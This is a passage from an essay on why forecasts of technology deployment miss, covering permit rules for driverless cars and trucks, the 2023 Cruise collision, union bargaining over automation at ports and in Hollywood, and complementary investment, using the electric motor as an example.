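| Evidence | If the forecaster is exaggerating | If it is the planning fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts by the same person | Later than the public date | The same as the public date |
| Payment for accuracy | The error shrinks | Little change |
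| Forecasts just before the company raises money | Earlier dates than usual | No difference |
| The company's own spending | It prepares for a later date | It prepares for the announced date |

Private forecasts would be the most useful evidence, but they rarely become public except through leaks and lawsuits. The evidence that has come out mostly concerns claims about the present. For example, the private warnings at Presto show that a motive influenced the company's claims, but not that its executives disbelieved their own forecasts.

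In METR's first trial of coding tools, the economists and machine-learning experts were badly wrong in their forecasts, even though METR had offered to pay them more for accurate answers. Neither explanation in the table fits that result, because these forecasters weren't selling anything and the work they were forecasting wasn't their own. Ignorance of how the tools would perform is enough to explain the error.

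Selection can make published forecasts too early even if no forecaster is biased. Suppose ten founders honestly estimate when their products will be ready, and some guess too early and others too late. If investors back the founder with the earliest date and reporters write about that company, the forecasts that reach the public will be too early on average. To detect this, a researcher would need forecasts from founders who failed to raise money as well as from those who succeeded.

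A company's spending is easier to observe. Waymo's 2018 minivan order committed the company to very little, so it is weak evidence of how many cars Waymo expected to need. Anthropic's commitments are larger and harder to dismiss as publicity. EconoTimes reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the latter amount is more than $100 billion a year, well above October's run rate of $81 billion. A company that privately expected its growth to stop would be foolish to sign such contracts. Anthropic has taken on much more of the risk that Amodei described in February.

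## Regulation, liability and permission to operate

A forecaster with good data and no reason to exaggerate can still get a deployment date wrong by leaving out the time a company needs to get permission. OpenAI needed no permit to release ChatGPT, but a company must get approval from two state agencies before it can carry paying passengers in driverless cars in California.

### Permission first or correction afterwards

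Some products, such as new medicines, need approval before they can be sold, while others go on sale first and regulators and courts deal with problems later. ChatGPT, for example, had been available for four months when Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023. Users in most other countries kept their access while OpenAI changed its privacy notices and age checks, and the service returned to Italy about four weeks later.

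Waiting for permission matters most when a product would otherwise spread quickly. If its use would double every three months, a one-year wait leaves it with

1 ÷ 2⁴ = 1/16

of the use it would otherwise have had at any date while that growth lasts. A forecaster who overlooks the wait will be 16 times too high, and one who expects a wait that never happens will be 16 times too low.

American cars fall under both systems. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can force a recall if a defect turns up later. A driverless car with ordinary controls therefore needs no federal approval, but the states decide whether it can use their roads with nobody at the wheel.

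### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car can use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it can carry passengers and charge them. The steps below come from the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

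1. The company tests its cars with a safety driver, under a DMV permit, for at least 50,000 miles. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000.
2. It tests them without a driver, under a second DMV permit, for the same distance again.
3. It submits a safety case and applies to the DMV for a deployment permit.
4. To carry passengers during the test stages, it needs a CPUC pilot permit, and the rides must be free.
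5. To charge fares, it needs a CPUC deployment permit, which it can get only if it has the DMV's.

The DMV adopted the mileage requirements in April 2026. They are no obstacle to a large company, since Tesla's unmonitored cars in Austin covered almost nine times the required 50,000 miles in a single week in October. They could slow a small truck developer considerably. Aurora drove 500,000 miles in three months with 34 trucks. At the same rate per truck, a company with five trucks would need about 20 months for each stage.

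The wait between permits can also be long. The CPUC approved Waymo's driverless pilot in November 2022 but didn't let it charge fares in San Francisco until August 2023, almost nine months later. By then Waymo had been running a public driverless service near Phoenix for nearly three years. San Francisco is harder to drive in than the Phoenix suburbs, so the permits account for only part of the nearly three-year gap between the two services.

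### Texas and Arizona

Texas passed a law in 2017 that let driverless vehicles use its roads without a state permit. It now requires one for commercial services, but the application is simple. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company acknowledges six statements about its vehicles, including that they are insured, can obey traffic law and can stop safely if the system fails. It must also give the police a plan for emergency crews. The authorisation is free and never expires. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* reports that Waymo was operating in four Texas cities before the requirement took effect.

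Arizona has asked for a similar written statement since 2018, and a driverless taxi company there also needs the ordinary ride-hailing permit.

| | California | Texas | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for a paid driverless service | Permits from two agencies, in stages | One authorisation, since 28 May 2026 | A written statement and a ride-hailing permit |
| Minimum test mileage | 50,000 per stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles | None | None |
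| Heavy trucks | Banned until April 2026 | Driverless freight since May 2025 | Allowed |

The states also differ in how they stop a service. California's DMV can suspend a permit at once, and it can now limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or driving in bad weather instead. Before stopping a service, Texas tells the company what is wrong and gives it time to fix the problem. If the company then appeals and the state doesn't hold a hearing within 60 days of requesting one, the authorisation is automatically reinstated.

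### Federal limits on cars without controls

Federal rules matter most for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, because the safety standards assume a human driver. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but it covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Ford's 2016 forecast that it would build a car with no steering wheel in volume by 2021 therefore depended on a change in the rules as well as on the technology. General Motors asked for an exemption in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle it had designed for Cruise. It still had no decision in July 2024, when it shelved the vehicle and blamed regulatory uncertainty.

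NHTSA (2026) did exempt Zoox's shuttle until July 2028 from parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, mirrors and brakes. The agency will decide where and how the shuttles can operate, and can widen those limits as the technology matures. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Amazon hopes eventually to build 10,000 a year, four times the exemption's annual limit. A forecast based on that figure would be far too high unless the rules change before 2028.

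These federal standards may well change. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software will drive, and is revising several other standards. In July, the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* also announced a three-year project to help develop the first federal standards for how well automated systems drive.

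Congress has been slow to act. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would override state laws on driverless cars and allow vehicles without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). By June, the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement on it. A transport bill that covers driverless trucks has advanced further. Another House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). It would give the government two years to write a national standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

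### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the driver of the first car fled.

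Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw had ended when the taxi first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection. They had expected officials to see the dragging in the video and never described it aloud.

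The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the CPUC allowed the company to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona, where no regulator had told it to.

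Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in early November to correct the software. The technical fix took about five weeks, but the company never carried passengers without a driver again. Vogt resigned as chief executive in November, and in December the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of reports to NHTSA, and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

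General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. It had forecast that Cruise would have revenue of $1 billion in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030. The main danger to that forecast was that one crash, if the company handled it badly, could stop the whole fleet, a risk that the cars' average crash rate didn't measure.

The suspension was probably only one reason General Motors left the robotaxi business. The company cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo AI a year before the collision, without a similar scandal. But Cruise lost more than a year while Waymo kept growing, which must have made the investment still needed look less worthwhile.

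Even a permissive state can withdraw permission after a serious accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Eight days later, Arizona's governor, who had welcomed the company's cars to the state, suspended its testing there. Uber never opened a driverless service of its own.

The risk also grows with the fleet. Suppose a failure serious enough to threaten a company's permits happens once every 50 million miles. A company that drives 5 million miles a year would expect one every ten years. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year at its spring 2026 pace, so it would expect four a year. A company can't reach Waymo's size without surviving failures that a small rival may never have, so a forecaster also has to estimate its reputation with regulators.

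### Driverless trucks in Texas

If regulation were the main reason driverless vehicles came late, they should have arrived on time where rules were loose. Trucks are a good test because California banned heavy driverless vehicles and Texas did not.

Aurora told investors in 2021 that it would begin driverless freight in late 2023. It later moved the date to 2024, and in October 2024 to April 2025. It began in May 2025, about 16 months after its original deadline. A few weeks later, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, so a forecast of trucks with empty cabs was wrong by even more. Texas law had allowed trucks with empty cabs throughout, and Aurora said the last delay was because it needed more time to finish validating the system.

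A federal rule did apply in every state. The driver of a truck that stops on a highway must set out warning triangles within ten minutes, which is impossible if nobody is on board. At 60 miles an hour, a crew in a van can cover ten miles in that time, or 20 miles of road if it can go either way. The route between Fort Worth and El Paso is about 600 miles long, so Aurora would need at least

600 ÷ 20 = 30 crews

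waiting along it, or a car following every truck.

The federal truck-safety agency refused to let Waymo and Aurora use flashing lights on the cab instead of placing warning triangles around a stopped truck (FMCSA, 2024). It published the refusal in late December 2024, two months after Aurora announced its last delay, and Aurora launched while the refusal still stood. The triangle rule would have made a large fleet expensive to run, but it can't explain much of the delay to a small launch.

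Aurora sued over the decision. After winning a temporary waiver in October 2025, it said it would drop the case, Truck Drivers US reports. In the first three months, the trucks' lights were on for a total of nearly ten hours, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). Aurora reported no collisions while its trucks were stopped with the lights on, but ten hours is far too little to show that the lights work as well as triangles. FMCSA still granted a five-year exemption in October 2026. OOIDA, an association of independent truckers, questioned whether the exemption was safe, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

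In April 2026 Aurora had 109 trucks and expected more than 200 by year's end. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. Aurora projects thousands of trucks within five years. These forecasts are ambitious, and Aurora's earlier dates were wrong, though it now has a working service.

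California is well behind Texas, having issued its first permits for self-driving heavy trucks in August 2026. The permits went to Aurora and Kodiak, and both must keep a safety driver at the wheel. The Next Web's *California’s first self-driving trucks are on the road* reports that the Teamsters union has asked a court to repeal the rules, arguing that the DMV failed to study their economic effects properly. Regulation clearly explains why California has no driverless freight when Texas does, but not why Texas had none in 2023 or 2024.

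Permits don't seem to be the main reason Waymo's fleet is so far below its 2018 plans, either. If they were, its business should have shifted towards the states with the fewest requirements. Yet most of its rides take place in California, the strictest of the three states, although it has been free to expand in Arizona since 2020. Tesla opened its Austin service with a monitor in the car, even though Texas required no permit at the time. The best example of regulation causing delay is Zoox, which carried passengers but could not charge them until it won its exemption.

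### Who pays after a crash

Companies have a reason to wait even where the law lets them start, because they may have to pay for what goes wrong. When a human driver causes a crash, the driver's insurer usually pays. A victim seeking compensation from the manufacturer generally has to prove that the vehicle was defective, which takes longer and costs more. Britain passed a law in 2018 that avoids some of this difficulty by having the insurer compensate the victim of a self-driving car first and then letting it pursue the manufacturer.

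A driverless taxi has no driver to blame, so the company that runs it is the obvious target for a claim. Police in California used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car committed a traffic offence. Under the DMV's new rules, they can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.

Responsibility is harder to divide when a person is supposed to be watching the system. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had taken his eyes off the road while using the car's Autopilot system. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. In the Uber case, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

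Who pays for failures affects how reliable a system must be before a company will sell it. In the earlier example of unchecked use, the system saved money only if it failed on fewer than 0.19% of tasks. If the seller pays only a third of the cost of each failure, it can tolerate a rate of 0.57%. A carmaker that leaves its customers responsible for failures can therefore sell a supervised system long before it could afford to run a driverless one, so its sales are little help in predicting when the driverless version will arrive.

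A company that accepts liability for a product already in use gives better evidence of readiness than one that announces a date, because it loses money if it is wrong. Mercedes-Benz, which began selling its Drive Pilot system in the United States in 2023, accepted responsibility for crashes the system caused, but only under narrow conditions, such as slow traffic on certain freeways. Those conditions were a good guide to what the system could do. Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability whenever its cars drove themselves, but it had no self-driving car to sell, so the promise cost it nothing and was of little use as a forecast.

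Waymo's insurance claims are a further sign that its cars are ready. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have generated.

### Whether rules build trust

Some people in the industry argue that regulation speeds deployment by reassuring the public. Kodiak's head of external affairs said that California's truck rules let innovation proceed while ensuring strong state oversight, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. But the rules also ended a ban, so Kodiak had good reason to welcome them. An industry group that represents Waymo supports the SELF DRIVE Act, but that law would also free its members from stricter state rules.

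Opinion polls provide little support for the argument. In surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA, 68% of drivers said in early 2023 that they were afraid of riding in a self-driving car. The share was 66% in early 2024, after the Cruise collision, and 61% a year later. Fear did not rise after the collision, but the decline could have come from the suspension, Waymo's safety record or familiarity.

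Waymo's experience in San Francisco is better evidence. Because California issued permits to each company, it could withdraw Cruise's without banning Waymo, which opened its San Francisco service to everyone eight months later. Without such a system, the state might have faced pressure to stop all driverless cars. But Waymo also kept operating in Phoenix, where Arizona had no comparable permits, so it may not have needed California's rules to keep the public's trust.

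## Labour resistance and union bargaining

Workers can also restrict deployment. The Teamsters have sued over California's truck rules, and unions of dockworkers, writers and actors have won detailed limits on what their employers can automate. Unions have the most influence where they can stop production, which partly explains why automation on American docks is subject to detailed conditions while chatbots spread through offices with little organised opposition.

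### Where the power comes from

Workers can slow or shape a new system in four main ways:

- They strike, or threaten to, until the employer accepts limits in a contract.
- They persuade legislators to require a human on board.
- They use a legal right to consultation before the employer introduces the system.
- They quietly leave it unused.

A strike is powerful when each day of it costs the employer a lot compared with what automation would save. Suppose automating a port terminal would save its owner $20 million a year and a strike would cost $10 million a day. Over a six-year contract the savings come to $120 million, and a strike wipes them out in

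120 ÷ 10 = 12 days.

An owner who expects a long enough strike will do better to give up automation until the contract ends. Dockworkers can stop cargo on the first day of a strike, while film studios can keep releasing finished work. This difference is probably one reason the 2023 writers' strike lasted 148 days and the 2024 dockworkers' strike only three.

Workers who would lose a strike can still be helped by a law, because passing one takes votes, not a stoppage. Consultation rights depend on a court or tribunal that will enforce them. Workers can also quietly refuse to use AI, which works because managers can't easily see it. This holds back integration more than adoption, because a firm that buys AI for its staff counts as a user in the Census Bureau's survey even if most of them ignore it.

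What workers get also varies. It may be a ban on a system, a delay before the employer can use it, payment for accepting it, or a rule on who decides how it is used.

| | Ban | Delay | Payment for consent | Control of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East and Gulf Coast ports, 2024–2030 | Fully automated terminals and equipment; remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Talks and arbitration before any purchase | Royalties on containers, first set in 1960 | A union operator controls each new yard crane's movements |
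| Writers, 2023 and 2026 | None | None | First-writer terms for reworking an AI script | The company can't require a writer to use AI |
| Actors, 2023 and 2026 | Most use of digital replicas during a strike | Notice and bargaining before using a synthetic performer | Minimum pay and residuals for replicas | The actor's consent |
| California truck bill, 2023 (vetoed) | Heavy trucks with nobody on board, for five years | None | None | None |
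| Washington DC robotaxi bill, 2026 (stalled) | More than 200 cars per operator | None | A right for ride-hailing drivers to organise | Limits on remote operators' hours and workload |

### The East and Gulf Coast ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Its three-day strike in October 2024 ended with a tentative deal on wages and an extension of the old contract to 15 January 2025 (Schuler, 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*). The two sides still had to negotiate over automation, under the threat of another strike. According to The Maritime Executive, the union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, and president-elect Donald Trump issued a strong statement against port automation in December. The two sides reached a deal in January, which nearly 99% of members voted for, according to the union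 (ILA, 2025).

Article XI of the *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' alliance, sets the rules on technology. Until 30 September 2030, employers can't develop terminals or use container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction". They also can't use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. The first ban is narrow, since a terminal where a person approves each lift would arguably escape it, but the rest of the article limits partial automation.

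To introduce most new technology, an employer must go through these steps:

1. It notifies the union in writing, describing the technology, its expected effects and the staff it will need.
2. It negotiates with the local union for up to 120 days, and can demonstrate the technology for about 30 of them.
3. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute.
4. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days.
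5. The arbitrator issues a binding decision within 30 days of the end of the arbitration.

The longest route therefore takes

120 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 210 days,

plus the arbitration itself, unless both sides agree to extend it. The employer can't buy the equipment in the meantime, so the wait adds to the delivery time, and each terminal has to go through the process separately. But this is a delay and not a veto, because an employer who keeps going will get a decision.

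The contract permits new remotely operated yard cranes. An operator must control each crane's movements, and the terminal must have at least one operator per crane whenever it is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Remote control often saves labour by letting one person look after several machines, as Waymo's agents do with its cars. The staffing rule removes much of that saving, though the terminal can still stack containers more densely.

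An operator that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a large terminal might accept as an operating expense. If the operator also refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union can withhold labour despite the contract's general no-strike clause. That threat is probably worth more to the union than the fine.

The contract also keeps a payment for the union's consent to an earlier wave of automation. Shipping containers let cargo owners pack goods far from the docks, and in 1960 arbitrators ordered employers to pay the union's members between 35 cents and $1 a ton for containers that other workers packed or unpacked. Employers still pay such royalties, which top up wages and fund health care. Containers came to dominate world shipping despite these payments.

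### Did the contract slow automation?

The bans predate 2024. S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers. The strike therefore can't explain why these ports had so little automation before it. The new contract gives ports more leeway to introduce technology but requires them to hire when they do, according to Fortune (2025). Supply Chain Dive reports that employers must now consult the union much earlier.

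On the West Coast, which is a rough comparison, the dockworkers' contract has allowed automation since 2008, but only a few terminals have installed it on a large scale. Cost and disruption must have deterred some of the others, so many East Coast terminals would probably have stayed conventional even without a ban. A forecast of full automation on the East Coast before October 2030 would almost certainly be wrong with or without the ban.

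Research gives limited support to employers' argument that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. In a 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, the industry reported that automation had cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but lowered productivity by 7% to 15%. Neither result comes from an experiment, and ports that automate may differ from the rest in land, labour costs and traffic. Still, the results suggest that the ban hurts terminal owners more than the people waiting for cargo.

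The ILA fears that automation will lower costs by cutting jobs. According to S&P Global, the union's president showed a video claiming that automation had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Dockworkers in Rotterdam went on strike over automation in January 2016 and won a guarantee against forced redundancies until mid-2020. The automated terminals kept running, so the guarantee was a concession in exchange for the workers' consent.

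### Writers and actors

The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike, dated 25 September 2023 by DLA Piper (2023), doesn't stop studios from generating scripts with AI, but it removes one way of saving money by doing so. According to the Writers Guild's *Know Your Rights*, AI-generated text doesn't count as literary material, so a studio that gives a writer an AI draft must treat the writer as the first author and can't pay only for a rewrite. The studio must also tell writers when material it gives them comes from AI.

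The agreement also gives writers a contractual right to refuse to use AI. A writer can use it if the company consents, but the company can't require it.

The 2026 agreement, which runs to 1 May 2030, kept these rules. According to the WGA, it adds a requirement that companies tell the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the agreement doesn't guarantee any. The talks focused more on the health fund than on AI, and the writers secured at least $321 million for the fund over the contract's term.

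Actors went further because AI can copy a particular person. In 2023, also after a long strike, their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract requiring producers to get actors' consent and pay them for digital replicas. The contract still let producers use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the actor. It also left pay open to negotiation when the producer used a replica someone else had made.

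Both rules changed in 2026, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers will need consent to dub with a replica in productions that start filming from July 2027. They must now pay at least the day rate for a replica they did not create, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a human performance would earn them.

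The new contract is strictest about synthetic performers, meaning AI-generated characters that look human but don't copy any recognisable actor. Producers agree not to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica, for which an actor would be paid. This standard is hard to meet because the two technologies can do much the same things.

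TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* points out that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human actor would have earned. If a studio risked paying only those wages, it could break the rule and be no worse off than if it had hired an actor.

Another clause protects the union's ability to stop production. During a strike, producers can't use a replica whenever they would need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this clause, studios could keep filming with replicas of striking actors, and every later clause would be harder to enforce.

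Little evidence exists yet on how much these contracts have slowed AI in film and television. Employment would be a poor measure, since the WGA says a contraction in the industry has already reduced the number of jobs. The contracts cover only companies that have signed them, so AI-made films could spread first among producers without union agreements. A fair test would compare the use of synthetic performers in union and non-union productions with similar budgets.

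### Bills that require a driver

The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, have tried to make human operators a legal requirement. In 2023 they backed a California bill, AB 316, which would have banned autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds from public roads unless a person was on board. Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* reports that the bill passed the Senate 36 to 2 and the Assembly 69 to 4, and that the ban would have lasted five years.

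Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that existing law gave the state enough authority. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override him, but California's legislators have not overridden a governor in more than forty years. Newsom vetoed a similar bill the following year, according to CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)*. Broad support in a legislature is therefore weak evidence that a ban will become law.

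Both sides could cite a large jobs estimate. The head of California's labour federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, according to Fortune (2023). FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California’s anti-autonomous truck bill* cites a federally funded study which found that driverless trucks could add more than 26,000 jobs a year nationwide. The two figures are compatible, since the first counts drivers who would lose their work and the second counts jobs gained across the economy.

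The veto of AB 316 had no immediate effect on the roads. FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* notes that state rules already required safety drivers in heavy trucks. The state's permits still require them. The bill would have slowed deployment only once a company was ready to remove the driver and the state was willing to allow it. So far, the unions' bills have delayed driverless trucks in California little, if at all.

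### Robotaxis in Boston, New York and other cities

Ride-hailing drivers can't use a strike against Waymo the way dockworkers can against a port. If they stopped work in a city with robotaxis, their passengers would switch to Waymo. Their best chance is to persuade politicians before the cars arrive.

Labour resistance worked in Massachusetts. The governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride-hailing in an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in spring 2026 after meeting labour leaders. Drawing on Boston Globe reporting, Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits the reversal to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers and whose power came from votes. Drivers' unions continued the campaign in October with a rally in Cambridge (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally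 against Waymo*).

According to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026), the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions had kept Waymo out of the city as of June 2026. The result can't be credited to labour alone, because taxi owners, like drivers, have money at stake.

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis will not cover Cambridgeport, a neighbourhood of Cambridge, and Greenwich Village in New York before 2035. His prediction could now come true because drivers kept the cars out, even if the cars could have handled the streets.

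Elsewhere the results are mixed:

- **Minneapolis:** The council passed an ordinance requiring human safety monitors in driverless cars, and the mayor vetoed it. An attempt to override the veto failed on a 7–5 vote in October, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters plan to try again.
- **Chicago:** Waymo is mapping the city, but Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, reports that drivers are raising concerns about job losses while state legislators weigh a pilot programme.
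- **Washington DC:** A bill to allow robotaxis stalled in committee in November amid arguments over jobs and safety, as Collins (2026) reports in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*.

The Minneapolis ordinance would have required paying the monitors at least the minimum wage, according to *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026). In practice, this condition on robotaxis would have been close to a ban, since a taxi with a paid monitor saves little or nothing.

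*DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill that would have allowed robotaxis in Washington and, in exchange, given ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally lack under federal law. The bill would also have capped each operator at 200 vehicles. Waymo's 4,000 cars in 14 cities average 286 per city, so the cap would have kept a mature service in Washington small.

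These disputes have clearly delayed service in some cities, but they have probably had less effect on the national total. A company with a limited number of cars can send them to Texas or Florida if Boston is closed to them. The lost markets will matter more if Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 vehicles, because it will need more places to operate them. Labour opposition also can't explain why Waymo missed its 2018 fleet targets in places where it was already allowed to operate.

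### Consultation rights in Germany and Australia

German employees can elect a works council to represent them, and an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology capable of monitoring staff. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This gives the council a say over the tool's design, such as what data it records, without a strike. Since 2021, a council assessing AI has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

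A case in Hamburg showed a limit of the right. A company let its staff use ChatGPT at work through their own accounts and issued guidelines for doing so. The works council asked the labour court to stop this, but the court refused in January 2024, partly because the employer couldn't see what employees did in private accounts and so couldn't use the tool to monitor them. The council would have had a much stronger case if the company had bought accounts that recorded employees' activity.

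In July 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal and argued that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, said the jobs were not redundant and let the staff choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave, though it kept the bot. Within weeks, the dispute had corrected an overestimate of how much work the AI would replace.

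### Why chatbots and coding tools met little resistance

Chatbots and coding assistants gave unions little to bargain over at first, because office workers could open ChatGPT in a browser without asking anyone, whereas dockworkers can't supply their own cranes. Many employers had no policy until their staff were already using the tools. Few of these workers had a union, since only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to one. Programmers who stop work for a day also do much less immediate damage than dockworkers who leave a ship unloaded.

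Early users also had reasons to like the tools. They chose which tasks to use AI for and could often keep some of the time it saved. Some programmers in METR's second trial held back tasks rather than do them without AI, which is the opposite of quiet refusal, though the trial probably attracted few people who disliked the tools.

One early exception came in December 2023, when video-game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, won a clause requiring the company to notify their union when AI might affect their work. Resistance became more organised in 2026, but mainly among people who already had strong unions or feared losing their whole job. The Writers Guild now tells members to refuse AI transcription of their pitches, because a transcript would give the company written material for free. Organised opposition among programmers has been too weak to noticeably reduce sales of coding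 agents.

This could change if employers start to impose the tools. Programmers who choose to use an assistant have little to bargain about, but unions and works councils know how to handle grievances about managers who set quotas for AI-written code or use the tools to measure output. Integration is therefore more likely than adoption to meet resistance, and adoption forecasts based on the easy early years may be a poor guide to integration.

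### Delay or better introduction

Delay does the most harm where a technology saves lives. Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week in spring 2026, or roughly 1,100 miles per car if the fleet was around 3,500. A fleet of 200 would cover about 11 million miles a year and, at Waymo's reported rates, have about 8 injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 43 over the same distance, or about 22 if they drove only the miles on which Waymo carries a passenger. Keeping such a fleet out of a city could therefore mean 15 to 35 more injury crashes a year. This estimate assumes that robotaxi rides replace human driving and that the cars would be as safe in a Boston winter as they are in Phoenix.

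The case against delaying automation is weaker on the docks, where the evidence that it speeds up cargo is poor. Bargaining can also produce an honest test of a technology, which employers and forecasters both need. Under the port contract, an employer must state in advance how a technology will affect safety, productivity and capacity. The union can later demand an audit by an outside firm to check that the technology "performs as presented". This amounts to a written forecast with independent scoring, which would have helped Nate's investors and Presto's customers.

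Supporters of the port deal also say it helps bring in technology. Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted* reports that both sides called it a "win-win" that would modernise ports and create jobs. Parties usually praise a contract they have just signed, so the number of new cranes that terminals install by 2030, compared with the number under the previous contract, would be better evidence.

Bargaining seems most useful when it tests an employer's claims or pays people who lose work, and most harmful when it keeps out a system that has already proved safer than the people it replaces. It also gives forecasters unusually precise dates. In 2030, the writers' contract expires on 1 May, the actors' on 30 June and the dockworkers' on 30 September. Any forecast for these industries that runs past 2030 depends partly on the outcome of the next negotiations. By then, AI will be able to do much more of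 the work, and a strike may cost employers less.

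## Complementary investment and the speed of scaling up

An employer may lose money on a new machine even if it works and no union limits its use. Most new machines become profitable only after complementary investment, meaning spending on equipment, data, training and reorganisation. Forecasters who consider only a machine's price and ability leave out this spending, so they expect deployment too early.

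Old equipment that still works delays the change further. Suppose a factory costs $90 a day to run and its owner has already paid for it. A better factory would cost $70 a day to run, plus $30 a day to pay for the building and machines. Switching would raise the owner's daily cost from $90 to $100, so it makes sense to keep the old factory. A new company has to buy equipment either way. If the old design costs $25 a day to buy, the new company would pay $115 a day in total for the old design and $100 for the better one, so it chooses the better one. New firms and new sites will therefore often adopt a technology years before established ones.

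### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of this kind of delay. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the motor's first use for driving factory machinery to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electricity.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving American factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
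| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

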